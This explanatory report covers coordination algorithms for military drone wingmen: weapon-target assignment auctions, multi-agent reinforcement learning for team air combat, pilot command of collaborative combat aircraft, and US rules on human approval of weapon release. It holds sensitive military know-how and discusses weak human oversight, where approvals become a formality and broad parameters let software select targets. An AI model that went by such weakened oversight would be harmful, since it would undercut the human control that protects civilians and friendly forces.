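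This kind of failure is probably rare. Mammadov and colleagues compared DMR with the best possible plan in 100 small random problems, with up to five targets, three aircraft and three weapons per aircraft. After one or two rounds, DMR's median result was almost as good as the best possible. They also generated 100 larger problems, with up to 30 targets, 15 aircraft and ten weapons per aircraft, and compared DMR with CBAA and GRAPE. GRAPE is a game-theory method in which each aircraft keeps switching to the target that scores best for it, until none would gain by switching. DMR had the best median result after every round. In most cases, the other methods took three to six rounds to approach the result DMR reached in one.

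The comparison with CBAA is weak evidence of which auction is better designed. The larger problems averaged about 44 weapons and 15 or 16 targets, so CBAA's limit of one weapon per target left most of the weapons unused, a handicap that Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge. GRAPE is a fairer comparison because it can send several weapons to one target, but it accepts changes from only one aircraft per round, so counting rounds favours DMR.

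Counting rounds is still reasonable, because waiting for messages usually takes longer than the calculations, and every transmission can reveal an aircraft's position. But a DMR round carries more data than a CBAA round. In the first DMR round, an aircraft with four missiles and six possible targets could send 24 bids of six numbers each, or 144 numbers, whereas a CBAA list needs only one bid per target. At 32 bits per number, the DMR bids total about 4,600 bits, which is small compared with the 173,000 bits per second needed to share 20 tracks.

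A bigger weakness is that no aircraft can start sorting until it has the bids from all the others, so one failed link could hold up the whole group. The method also assumes that aircraft don't know how many others there are, so it is unclear how they would know that all the bids had arrived. Mammadov and colleagues left the Xi'an method out of their comparison partly because it needs synchronised rounds, but DMR needs them too. Their experiments varied the numbers of aircraft, weapons and targets, but not the quality of the links. A practical version of DMR would need a time limit and a rule for going ahead without missing bids, but different aircraft might then work from different sets.

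### Reassigning weapons as the fight changes

A plan starts to go out of date as soon as the first missile hits or misses. In *shoot-look-shoot*, the group fires some of its weapons, checks the results and then assigns the rest, so it can avoid wasting missiles on targets it has already destroyed.

In the worked example, if all three weapons fire at once, the best plan leaves an expected surviving value of 2.6. Suppose instead that weapons 2 and 3 attack A first, while weapon 1 waits. They destroy A with probability 0.8. If they succeed, weapon 1 attacks B and leaves 0.6. If they fail, weapon 1 attacks A and leaves 2 + 6 = 8. The expected surviving value is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.08, a fifth less than 2.6.

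Pytlak and colleagues use *receding horizon* planning. At each stage, the program plans all the remaining stages, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. Planning in advance for every possible sequence of hits and misses would be impractical, because even 20 targets, each either alive or destroyed, have more than a million combinations.

Simulations compared firing in three stages with firing a single salvo, repeating each test 200 times. With 400 weapons and 400 targets, the surviving targets were worth an average of about 2,460 points after the salvo and between 1,270 and 1,330 after the staged plans. About 40 targets survived in both cases, so the improvement came from destroying the more valuable ones. With 40 weapons against 20 targets, the salvo left about 20 points and the staged plans left none. With 20 weapons against 80 targets, staging made no clear difference,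 probably because the salvo had few spare weapons to waste on firing at the same target twice.

Planning the first stage of the 400-weapon case took two to three seconds, and the 40-weapon case took about 0.03 seconds. A group of aircraft could therefore replan whenever a track changed, if one computer had all the data.

These tests are good evidence that the calculation is fast enough, but weaker evidence that staging works in air combat. The program always received exact information about which targets had been destroyed. No new targets appeared after the first stage, although Pytlak and colleagues say they studied the problem because new targets can arrive. Their model also ignores uncertainty about the future when planning, and they say that finding a large-scale method that accounts for it is an open problem.

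Looking also takes time, because a long-range missile can take 40 seconds to arrive, and an approaching aircraft can fire back during that time. Staged firing therefore suits a defender with time for several shots much better than a fighter whose opponent is about to come within range. The tests did not include this risk, because their targets never fired.

Planning too often can also do harm. If two assignments are almost equally good, small changes in the tracks may make the group switch back and forth, and every switch makes an aircraft turn and lose speed. DMR accepts any change with a positive return, however small, so in a moving fight it would probably need to require a minimum gain. The group can also reassign a missile less freely after launch.

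### What the formula leaves out

Even the best plan depends on kill probabilities that may be wrong. Weapon 1 was assigned to B because its estimated chance of a kill there was 0.9. If the true figure is below 0.75, the greedy plan is better, and at 0.4 the plan that was meant to be best leaves 5.6 against the greedy plan's 3.5. A planner could vary the probabilities and choose a plan that does reasonably well in most cases.

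Auctions can make estimation errors worse, because an aircraft that overestimates its chances bids too much and tends to win. In Brunet's simulations, large uncertainty about the environment did not slow agreement between the aircraft, but it could make their assignments significantly worse.

The formula also treats hits and misses as independent. Weapons 2 and 3 together leave A a 20% chance of surviving only if one missile's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. If both rely on the same bad track, or the same manoeuvre defeats both, A's chance could be as high as 40%. A third missile of the same type, fired from the same direction, may add much less than the formula predicts. Missiles with different seekers or from different directions are less likely to fail together, but the formula doesn't account for this.

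Red can also react by turning, which can change every kill probability before the missiles arrive, including those of aircraft that have not yet fired. Even a missile that misses may force red to break off its own attack, which can matter more to blue than the small chance of a hit. The formula doesn't count this benefit or the danger to the aircraft that fires. DMR's weapon cost could represent some of that danger, but the danger depends on where the aircraft will be while it supports the missile. A group could learn such trade-offs through training instead of having them written into a formula.

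The most serious omission from the assignment model is misidentification. Every entry on the target list has a positive value, so destroying it always improves the score. If a friendly or civilian aircraft gets onto the list, a better algorithm only makes the attack on it more efficient. Lowering the value of uncertain tracks doesn't solve this, because the planner may still assign missiles to them if it has enough to spare. Identification therefore has to come before assignment, as a condition that no score can override, and a person still has to authorise the shot.

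## How a group is trained to act as a team

An assignment plan specifies which aircraft attacks which target, but not which one should draw the enemy's attention while the other gets into position, when the two should swap roles, or whether one should break off to help its wingman. Developers can write rules for these decisions, or they can train the aircraft together using a reward that reinforces whatever cooperation wins fights. Pairs and trios trained together have beaten other software in simulation, but in most of the experiments it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from teamwork and how much from each aircraft fighting better.

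### The problem the team has to solve

Researchers call it a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the actions taken in it. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, build it from these parts, for a team of n aircraft:

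| Symbol | Meaning | In a fight between two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | Where all the aircraft and missiles are, including a missile that blue has not detected |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to aircraft i | Turning, climbing, firing |
| P(s′ ∣ s, a₁, …, aₙ) | The chance that state s leads to s′, given every aircraft's action | The physics of flight, and how red reacts |
| R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) | One reward for the whole team | For example, 1 for a win |
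| Ωᵢ | The observations aircraft i can receive | Its own radar tracks and warnings |
| O(o₁, …, oₙ ∣ a₁, …, aₙ, s′) | The chance of each combination of observations | Whether each radar detects red |

A policy πᵢ turns everything that aircraft i has observed so far into its next action. The team needs the combination π₁, …, πₙ with the highest expected total reward over T decisions:

maximise E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, a₁, …, aₙ) ]

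The definition includes Red's reactions in P instead of treating Red as a player, so it suits an opponent with fixed habits. If Red learns, the problem becomes a game between the two sides.

The training problem grows quickly as aircraft are added to the team. If each aircraft chooses among 12 commands, a pair has 144 combinations per decision and a group of six has nearly 3 million. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the number of possible situations also grows exponentially.

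The uneven information makes planning even harder. A single aircraft can summarize its observations as a probability for each possible state and plan from those probabilities. An aircraft in a team must also consider what its teammates might have observed, because that determines what they will do. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) explains this difficulty. Suppose that each aircraft starts from a known situation, has two possible actions, and receives one of two observations after each action. Over three decisions it can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, which makes 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, or 16,384 combinations for a pair. Over five decisions there are 31 histories and about 2 billion policies, so a pair has more than 4 billion billion combinations, and a third aircraft multiplies that number by about 2 billion.

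Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best combination is *NEXP-complete* for two or more aircraft, provided that T is smaller than the number of states. No method can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Exact methods need only exponential time for one aircraft with partial information, so the added difficulty comes from the second aircraft. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that a related problem is much easier if the agents cannot affect each other's movements or observations, and if together they observe everything. Neither condition holds in air combat. When one aircraft fires a missile, red turns, which changes what the wingman detects, and there may be a missile that no aircraft on the team has detected.

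### Training together and acting apart

Developers therefore try to improve a reasonable combination instead of searching for the best one. The simplest way is to let each aircraft learn alone, treating its teammates as part of the environment. But the teammates are learning too, so their behaviour changes. If blue's wingman stops covering its left side, a manoeuvre that was safe becomes dangerous, even though blue flies it the same way.

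*Centralised training with decentralised execution* eases this problem. During training, a program scores the team's actions using the simulator's full state, including any missile that no aircraft has detected. The policies receive only what each aircraft would observe in flight. After training, the developers discard the scoring program and keep the policies.

The usual method is *multi-agent proximal policy optimisation* (MAPPO), which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. It uses two networks, an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor is the policy, and identical aircraft share one actor, so each learns from the others' experience. They can still act differently because their observations differ. The critic estimates V(s), the reward the team can expect from the full state s.

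Training repeats three steps. First, the aircraft fight with the current actor. Then the program checks whether each step turned out better or worse than the critic expected:

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward at that step and γ the discount. Adding up δ over the following steps, with shrinking weights, gives the *advantage* A of the action. In the third step, the program adjusts the actor to maximise

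E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. Suppose that ε is 0.2, and that an aircraft had a 20% chance of covering its wingman and did so with good results. Raising that chance improves the score up to 24%, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. This stops a few lucky fights from changing the policy too much, which matters more in a team, where every change also alters the conditions that the teammates are learning in. The minimum deals with changes in the wrong direction. If the chance of covering has fallen to 10%, ρ is 0.5. The clipped value would stay at 0.8A whatever the actor did next, but the smaller value, 0.5A, still rewards putting the mistake right.

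Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO matched or beat more elaborate methods in most of their tests, all of which were games. The central critic was not always the reason, since a version whose critic received only one agent's observations often did about as well. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, the version with the central critic averaged 23.9 points and the one with the local critic 24.0 with two players, but 23.0 and 20.8 with five. In the largest StarCraft battle, with 27 units against 30, teams trained with the better form of the central critic won 94% of the time, and those trained with the local critic won 70%. Knowledge of the full state seems to help mainly in larger teams, whereas most air combat experiments have used pairs. But some evidence from air combat suggests that it helps small teams too. In *DRG-MAPPO*, Liu, Gao and colleagues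 (2026) found that independent learning earned the lowest rewards of any method they tried, with only two aircraft on each side.

### Working out who earned the reward

Even with a good critic, training must include a way to identify which aircraft's actions led to a win. This is called *credit assignment*, and a badly chosen reward can credit the wrong actions. In the following toy example, which uses invented numbers, aircraft 1 always attacks, and aircraft 2 can either attack too or cover aircraft 1.

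| Plan | Reward of aircraft 1 | Reward of aircraft 2 | Total | Team's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Aircraft 2 covers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 70% |

If each aircraft learns from its own reward, aircraft 2 learns to attack, and the team ends up with the worse plan. Adding the two rewards does not help, because the total also favours attacking. The reward has to depend on the team's goal. With a shared reward of 1 point for a win, covering is worth 0.7 points and attacking 0.5.

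However, a shared reward is harder to learn from. Each fight ends in a win or a loss, so the team needs about 50 fights with each plan before a gap of 20 percentage points clearly stands out from chance. The critic can speed up learning. If aircraft 2 has been covering half the time, the critic's estimate, V(s), is 0.6 before the choice. Once the critic is trained well enough to value the covered position at 0.7, it can credit covering with +0.1 before the fight ends. But if aircraft 1 makes a serious mistake at the same moment, V(s) falls and both aircraft are penalized. Only many fights with different combinations of actions can separate the effects of each aircraft's actions, and every additional aircraft makes this slower.

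Dantas and colleagues used a team reward in their two-against-two experiments, which come from a thesis completed in June 2025 and summarised in November 2026. For each pair of one blue and one red aircraft, α is the angle between blue's nose and the direction of red, and β is the angle between red's nose and the direction of blue. The main part of the reward is the average over all four pairs of

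(β − α) / 180°

Each pair of one blue and one red aircraft scores +1 if blue is pointing at red and red is pointing away, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if they are nose to nose. Suppose both red aircraft are chasing one blue aircraft, which is flying directly away from them, while the other blue aircraft follows behind the red ones. The two pairs with the chased aircraft score −1 each and the other two score +1 each, so the team gets 0, the same as when all four meet head-on. An individual reward would give the chased aircraft −1 and teach it to avoid acting as bait.

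The researchers trained four standard algorithms five times each. PPO, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO extends, reached the highest reward. It converged faster when one shared policy flew both blue aircraft than when it flew only the leader alongside a scripted wingman. Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots then watched recordings and recognised mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and changes of target from their own training, although nobody had programmed these behaviours.

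Pilots are good judges of whether a manoeuvre looks like teamwork, but their judgement does not show that the team reward caused it. In preliminary tests with individual rewards, the aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. Dantas and colleagues describe these tests as qualitative, not as a controlled comparison, and report no win rates. The reward is calculated from angles and speeds, not victories, so it could still favour a plan that scores well but wins less often, as the total does in the toy case.

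The fixed height and unchanging opponents made the fights easier than real ones, and so did two other simplifications. Each episode ended as soon as any aircraft was lost, so training never covered fighting on without a wingman. Both blue aircraft also received the same observation of the whole scene, which a real pair would have only while its links worked.

### A commander above three skills

Another way to make team training manageable is to teach each aircraft to fight before teaching it to cooperate. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, October 2025) did this for close-range gun fights between mixed teams of F-16s and older, slower A-4s. It trained three skills in one-against-one fights: *attack*, to destroy the opponent; *engage*, to get behind it; and *defend*, to move away. The opponents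 got harder in four stages, from aircraft following random routes to a mixture of trained policies.

The researchers then fixed the skills and trained a *commander* policy in three-against-three fights. Every aircraft has its own copy of the commander, so no single commander oversees the group. Each copy receives information about its own aircraft, the two nearest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft. It picks one of the three skills and can choose again after at most 15 control decisions. The researchers trained the policy using a method closely related to MAPPO, with a central critic. This method penalises large changes to the policy gradually instead of clipping them.

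In 1,000 test fights of each size, the opponents had the same three skills but picked among them at random, choosing attack 70% of the time. A win meant destroying every opponent.

| Fight | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins when trained with MAPPO | Wins with one network and no separate skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | 90% | 3% | 7% | 88% | 0% |
| 5 against 5 | 87% | 4% | 9% | 82% | 0% |
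| 10 against 10 | 83% | 6% | 11% | 80% | 0% |

The single network may have scored zero because it had to learn to fly, shoot and choose tactics all at once, because its opponents were strong, or because it did not have the staged training, and the results don't show which. Since both sides had the same skills, the 90% mainly measures how much better it is to choose a skill sensibly than to choose at random. Commanders that ignored their teammates might have done almost as well, but the experiment did not include any.

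The reward is another reason for doubt. Each commander earned between 1 and 5 points for a kill by its own aircraft and lost 5 if that aircraft was destroyed, so covering a teammate earned nothing, as in the toy case. The trained commanders chose attack about three-quarters of the time and defend no more than 7% of the time. That may have been the right balance here, because the simulated gun left little time for a teammate to help. An aircraft within 3.5 kilometres and inside the cone of fire had an 80% chance of being destroyed in each hundredth of a second.

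### Opponents that evolve with the team

A team trained against one opponent may learn only how to beat that opponent. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (May 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this with ACE-MAPPO. Each side had two aircraft with four missiles each, and the sides started at opposite ends of an area 200 kilometres long and 100 wide. The policy chose among ten commands, such as turning, diving or launching a missile.

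ACE-MAPPO trains a team through a form of self-play against a collection of up to 50 opponents. The collection starts with one rule-based program and gains a copy of the current policy whenever that policy wins more than half its fights against the program. Each opponent's difficulty is its win rate against the rule-based program. Training draws mostly on opponents near a target difficulty, which rises in small steps as the team improves.

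Every 20 fights, the method also makes five randomly altered copies of the policy and tests each in ten fights. If the best copy's total team reward is clearly higher than the current policy's, the method moves the policy part of the way towards that copy. A third mechanism stores the most instructive fights and reuses them for training, whereas plain MAPPO learns only from recent ones.

The team's win rate settled at about 90% after roughly 1,000 of the 2,500 training fights. Li and colleagues then tested the finished policy in 1,000 fights against each rival method, including plain MAPPO, and it had a clear advantage. These tests are better evidence than the training win rate, which depends on the opponents. A version trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty also had a high win rate, which Li and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Their measure of difficulty has a weakness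 too, because an opponent could do badly against the rule-based program and still have the tactic that beats the current team.

The ACE-MAPPO results are good evidence for training against varied opponents, but weak evidence that the two aircraft learned to work as a team. Each aircraft receives 19 numbers about itself, the nearest enemy and the nearest missile, and none about its wingman. Two aircraft that share a policy can still learn compatible habits, but neither can notice that the other is in trouble or has already fired at the same target. In the fight that Li and colleagues describe in detail, the aircraft first dodge missiles and then turn to attack, which each could have done alone.

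### Learning to take and swap roles

Four months later, in DRG-MAPPO, Liu and colleagues at the same research institute in Beijing added the wingman's distance, direction, relative speed and remaining missiles to each aircraft's observations. A higher-level policy assigns each aircraft the role of "leader" or "supporter" for a fixed period, because the aircraft behaved inconsistently when they could change roles at every step. The reward combines shared points for kills and wins with individual points for good position and for avoiding missiles.

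The policy's win rate peaked at 87% in training. In a tournament with 200 fights per pairing, it averaged 69.9% against the other methods. In one recorded fight, the supporter kept flying forward and drew enemy fire while the leader went round the side. Later both attacked the same opponent, and the supporter scored the hit.

Liu and colleagues say that attacking together emerged without an explicit reward, but they also trained the network to predict which enemy should come first, using a formula that raises an enemy's priority for every friendly missile already chasing it. This pushes the pair towards a shared target whether or not a second missile is worth firing, whereas in weapon-target assignment each extra weapon adds less value. Liu and colleagues also write that each aircraft acts on local observations alone, yet their formula for the policy includes a summary of the full state,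 so the system may be less decentralised than they describe. If the aircraft need that summary in flight, they also need links to supply it.

Changes of role are easier to follow in volleyball. In *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) simulated teams of three quadrotors with rackets. Each team has at most three hits to send the ball over the net. They first trained seven skills, such as passing, setting and attacking. They then held the skills fixed and used self-play to train a central strategy that reassigns the drones' skills whenever a racket hits the ball or the ball crosses the net. Finally, they trained the skills and the strategy together, rewarding both for the team's results.

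After the second stage, the teams always passed, set and attacked. After the third, the setter sometimes knocked the ball straight over the net, and under the strategy, the drone that would normally have attacked hovered instead. Nobody had designed this shot, which human players call a "dump". The final teams won 71.5% of their games against those from the second stage, and an average of 82.9% against five other methods.

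Adjusting all the skills at the same time reduced the win rate almost to zero, but adjusting them one at a time worked. Training also required a penalty for changing the skills too much from their original form, because the team's result alone provided feedback too rarely to guide learning.

The volleyball study is the clearest of these examples of a team developing its own division of labour, because the skills and the game stayed the same and the division appeared only after joint training. Its central strategy, however, is given the exact position of all six drones, and the rules allow every drone time to reorganise after each touch. The physical tests covered only single drones, one of which bounced a ball 29 times in a row.

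### Larger teams, mixed aircraft and unfamiliar partners

The best evidence that training carries over to larger teams comes from the Swiss commanders, which trained at three against three and still won 83% of their fights at ten against ten. This was possible because the size of their observations doesn't depend on the number of aircraft. However, each aircraft in a group of ten receives information about only one friendly aircraft, so several may go after the same opponent. The test also did not include a large enemy group that coordinated its actions. Other designs must be retrained for larger groups, because the DRG-MAPPO network has an identity slot for each aircraft and the volleyball strategy has one output per drone. Li et al. and Liu et al. both leave larger groups to future work. Sun and Tan present their MAPPO runs with pairs as a check of the software, not as evidence of coordination.

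The Swiss teams also mixed two types of aircraft, which flew differently but had the same gun. Each type had its own commander and its own three skills, and most stages of training took up to 30 hours on one 32-core processor, which is practical for a handful of types. An earlier version by Selmonaj and colleagues gave one type rockets and the other a longer-range cannon, but kept all the aircraft at one height. None of these experiments covers a team in which one aircraft has the better radar and another carries most of the missiles, although dividing the work should matter most in such a team.

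The largest gap in the research is how aircraft perform with partners they didn't train with. Aircraft that train together can settle on habits that work only among themselves. Suppose the left-hand aircraft always attacks first in one pair, while the right-hand aircraft does in another pair trained separately. Both pairs may win equally often, but if the left-hand aircraft from the first pair flies with the right-hand aircraft from the second, both will attack at once, and the remaining two, if paired, will both wait. The tournaments by Li and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues don't test for this, because they change a team's opponents but not its members. The Brazilian study comes a little closer by pairing a learned leader with a scripted wingman, but the leader had trained with that wingman from the start.

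People are also unfamiliar partners for trained aircraft. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes connecting trained aircraft to a military simulator where a person with a joystick can fly with or against them, but it reports no results from mixed teams. The US Air Force could face the same problem between machines, since a common interface lets competing companies' software fly its aircraft but does not give separately trained policies shared conventions for coordinating.

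## How a human crew directs the group and who decides to fire

A person can steer an unmanned aircraft, give it one task after another, or state an aim and some limits and leave the rest to the software. Stating an aim takes the least of the person's time but leaves the most decisions to the software. The US Air Force has promised that a person will still decide on every weapon release by a CCA. How much control this gives the person depends on how much time they have to decide and how wide the limits are.

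### From steering to stating an aim

| Form of command | What the person sends | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Constant stick and throttle movements | How to keep the aircraft stable |
| Tasks | "Patrol here" or "intercept that aircraft" | The path, speed and manoeuvres |
| Aim and limits | "Keep red out of this area until 14:30, and stay west of this line" | Which tasks to do, and when |

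A fighter pilot can't realistically steer a second aircraft. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* points out that the pilot already has to fly, manage sensor data, assess threats and decide on weapons.

In recent tests, pilots have therefore mostly assigned tasks to the drones. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct General Atomics' MQ-20 over a Nevada test range, a first for the Air Force's drone wingman effort, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). When an F-22 and an MQ-20 flew together again in February 2026, the pilot could order a manoeuvre, change the drone's waypoints, send it on combat air patrol or have it engage an airborne threat, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*. The threats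 were simulated, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

A pilot's orders to a drone vary widely in how much they leave the software to decide. A new waypoint sets where the drone goes. An order to engage a threat can leave the software to choose the approach, the height and when to turn away, which are most of the decisions in the engagement. If the order were to keep enemy aircraft out of an area, the software would also have to choose which ones to engage. The pilot would then depend much more on the limits set on the software, and the software would decide any case those limits didn't cover.

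### The F-22 test of October 2026

CCAs flew alongside crewed fighters in summer 2026, but the fighter pilots did not control them. In early October, an F-22 pilot controlled one in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying the pilot was "issuing high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". The drone's autonomy software carried out the orders, with what the Air Force called dynamic flight manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

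So the pilot gave the drone its task, and the software decided how to fly it. Who chose the tactics is less clear, because "high-level" could describe an order to intercept a particular aircraft or an order to defend an area. If the order was to defend an area, the software might have picked the target itself.

The test is good evidence that a fighter in flight can command a CCA, because it used an actual CCA, while the earlier flights had used the MQ-20 as a stand-in. It is much weaker evidence about combat, because the pilot directed only one drone and the combat tasks were simulated. The Air Force plans to pair CCAs with the F-22 first, and is considering the F-16, F-35A and two versions of the F-15.

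### What passes each way, and who is in control

In a test announced in May 2026, a pilot in a parked F-35 used a tablet to order an airborne MQ-20 drone to manoeuvre and change position, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. The orders travelled through a satellite in low orbit. The drone sent back responses, along with its location, altitude and velocity.

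This is enough to direct the flying, but a pilot would need more to approve a shot. The drone would have to report which track it proposed to attack, how the group had identified it, how old and uncertain the data was, and which other aircraft were nearby. The pilot can answer yes or no, but the answer must apply to one track and should expire quickly. If the pilot approves an attack on red, red's path then crosses that of a friendly aircraft, and the fusion software swaps the two tracks, the approval now applies to the friendly aircraft. The software could cancel an approval whenever it became unsure which track was which, but the pilot would then have to decide again with less time.

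Control may also have to pass from a crew on the ground to a pilot in the air. The Air Force is developing a portable command post for the ground crew. It tested prototypes on 5–7 August 2026 to see how easily crews could move them and how easily the software could be adapted, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

A handover should leave exactly one person in charge, but the messages that arrange it can get lost. As in the coordinated attack problem, neither controller can be certain that the other has agreed. One workaround is for the aircraft to keep a record of its current controller and accept commands only from that person. It changes the record only after the old controller has released control and the new one has accepted it. If the aircraft's confirmation is then lost, one of the two people may be wrong about who is in charge, but the aircraft still has only one controller.

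The new controller also needs to know the drone's task, limits, fuel and remaining weapons. Any approval to fire should probably lapse at the handover, because the new controller may not know what the old one based it on.

### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

Each of these tests paired one pilot with one drone, so none of them shows how many a pilot could manage. The pilot's time sets a rough upper limit. If each drone needs s seconds of attention in every period of T seconds, and the pilot can spare a fraction f of their time, the largest number of drones N is:

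N = f · T / s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot can spare a third of their time and that each drone needs one order a minute, which takes 8 seconds to give. N is then ⅓ × 60/8 = 2.5, so the pilot can direct two drones. If the pilot has to steer a drone, it needs attention all the time, so s equals T and N is ⅓, which means the pilot can't manage even one.

An average can hide the worst moments, such as when three drones find targets at almost the same time. If the pilot needs 15 seconds to examine each proposed shot, the third drone waits 30 seconds for its turn. Two fighters flying towards each other can come 18 kilometres closer in that time.

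The pilot can save time by giving the whole group one order, since "defend this area" takes no longer to send to six aircraft than to two. But the number of approvals still grows with the number of shots. Better software can cut the time the pilot spends on orders almost to nothing, but the group will still have to wait for consent to fire.

The real values of f and s have to come from experiments with pilots. Selmonaj and colleagues, who connected trained aircraft to a military simulator, wrote in 2025 that interaction between people and AI in defence settings with several agents was "relatively unexplored". They plan to record how people behave with the aircraft and to ask real pilots for feedback. A useful experiment would vary the number of drones while the pilot also flew and fought, because someone who can direct four drones from a desk may manage fewer in a hard turn. It would count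 mistakes in the pilot's own flying as well as wrong approvals.

### When approval becomes a formality

A pilot who trusts the software too much approves whatever it proposes. One who trusts it too little overrides good decisions, or checks them for so long that the chance to act passes. An odd manoeuvre, like the one that lifted the X-62A's crew out of their seats, could cause such distrust even if it was the right one.

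Reliable software can encourage too much trust. If 2% of the proposed shots are at the wrong aircraft, a pilot has about an even chance of receiving 34 correct proposals in a row. During such a run, a pilot who approves everything without looking does as well as one who checks carefully, and is faster. The pilot may well learn to stop checking, and the software's 98% success rate would not reveal the change. An air force could test for it by inserting wrong proposals into simulated exercises and counting how many the pilots reject.

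Lack of time makes it harder for a pilot to check a target properly. In ten seconds a pilot can read the label on a track and press a button, but may not be able to compare the track with data from another sensor or ask another crew about it. If the label comes from the same software that proposed the shot, the pilot has no independent evidence for approving or rejecting it.

A person *in the loop* has to approve an action before the software takes it, while a person *on the loop* can only stop it. The difference matters when the pilot is too busy to answer, because the drone then holds its fire if the pilot is in the loop and shoots if the pilot is on the loop.

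If a person checks a target only against an outdated label, more time will not help them find the error. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military site early in its war against Iran, reportedly because of outdated data. Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the operation, or one every 86 seconds on average. A large staff can examine many targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. The article also does not establish that AI chose the school.

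### The rules in December 2026

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it was meant to reduce the risk that failures would lead to unintended attacks. It listed failures such as lost communications, problems in how people and machines interact, coding errors and cyberattacks.

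The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, 2023). It provides for senior officials to review these weapons, with some exceptions, but does not ban them. Anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). According to *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions, and any AI in it must be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles.

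None of this requires a person to approve each shot. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with a review process for weapons that need no further human intervention once activated, unless "in the loop" includes whoever activated the weapon, in which case the phrase would rule out very little. The term "autonomous weapons" is just as unclear. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon needs to update its definitions because nobody can agree on what the term means.

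The directive, and with it these requirements, may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told national security agencies to adapt their policies to adopt AI faster, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). President Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September. The 2023 version was still in force when NOTUS reported the order. A Senate defence bill, which had not reached the floor at the time of that report, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define those levels.

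For CCAs, the Air Force has promised more than the 2023 directive requires. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, issued after a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". Only a human operator, who keeps command of the aircraft at all times, decides whether to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

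The two statements are compatible if the pilot approves one target and the software then handles the aiming, timing and release. Narrow parameters, such as "this track, within the next 20 seconds", leave the decision with the pilot. The statements are harder to reconcile if the parameters can be as broad as "any hostile aircraft in this area for the next ten minutes". That would let the software select and engage targets, which is how the directive defines an autonomous weapon. The announcement sets no limit on how broad the parameters may be, and a later Air Force leadership could change the policy it states.

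International rules on autonomous weapons are further off. In November 2026 governments at the United Nations decided to start drafting them, but left open whether they would be legally binding.

### A person in every firing decision, or delegation within limits

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the bill's provisions, argues that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Her fellow Democrat Ruben Gallego argues that removing people from these decisions makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. The Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for mistakes. This is easier to apply when a particular person approved a particular shot. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) also worry about accountability, and propose combining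 meaningful human control with limits built into the system and oversight throughout its life.

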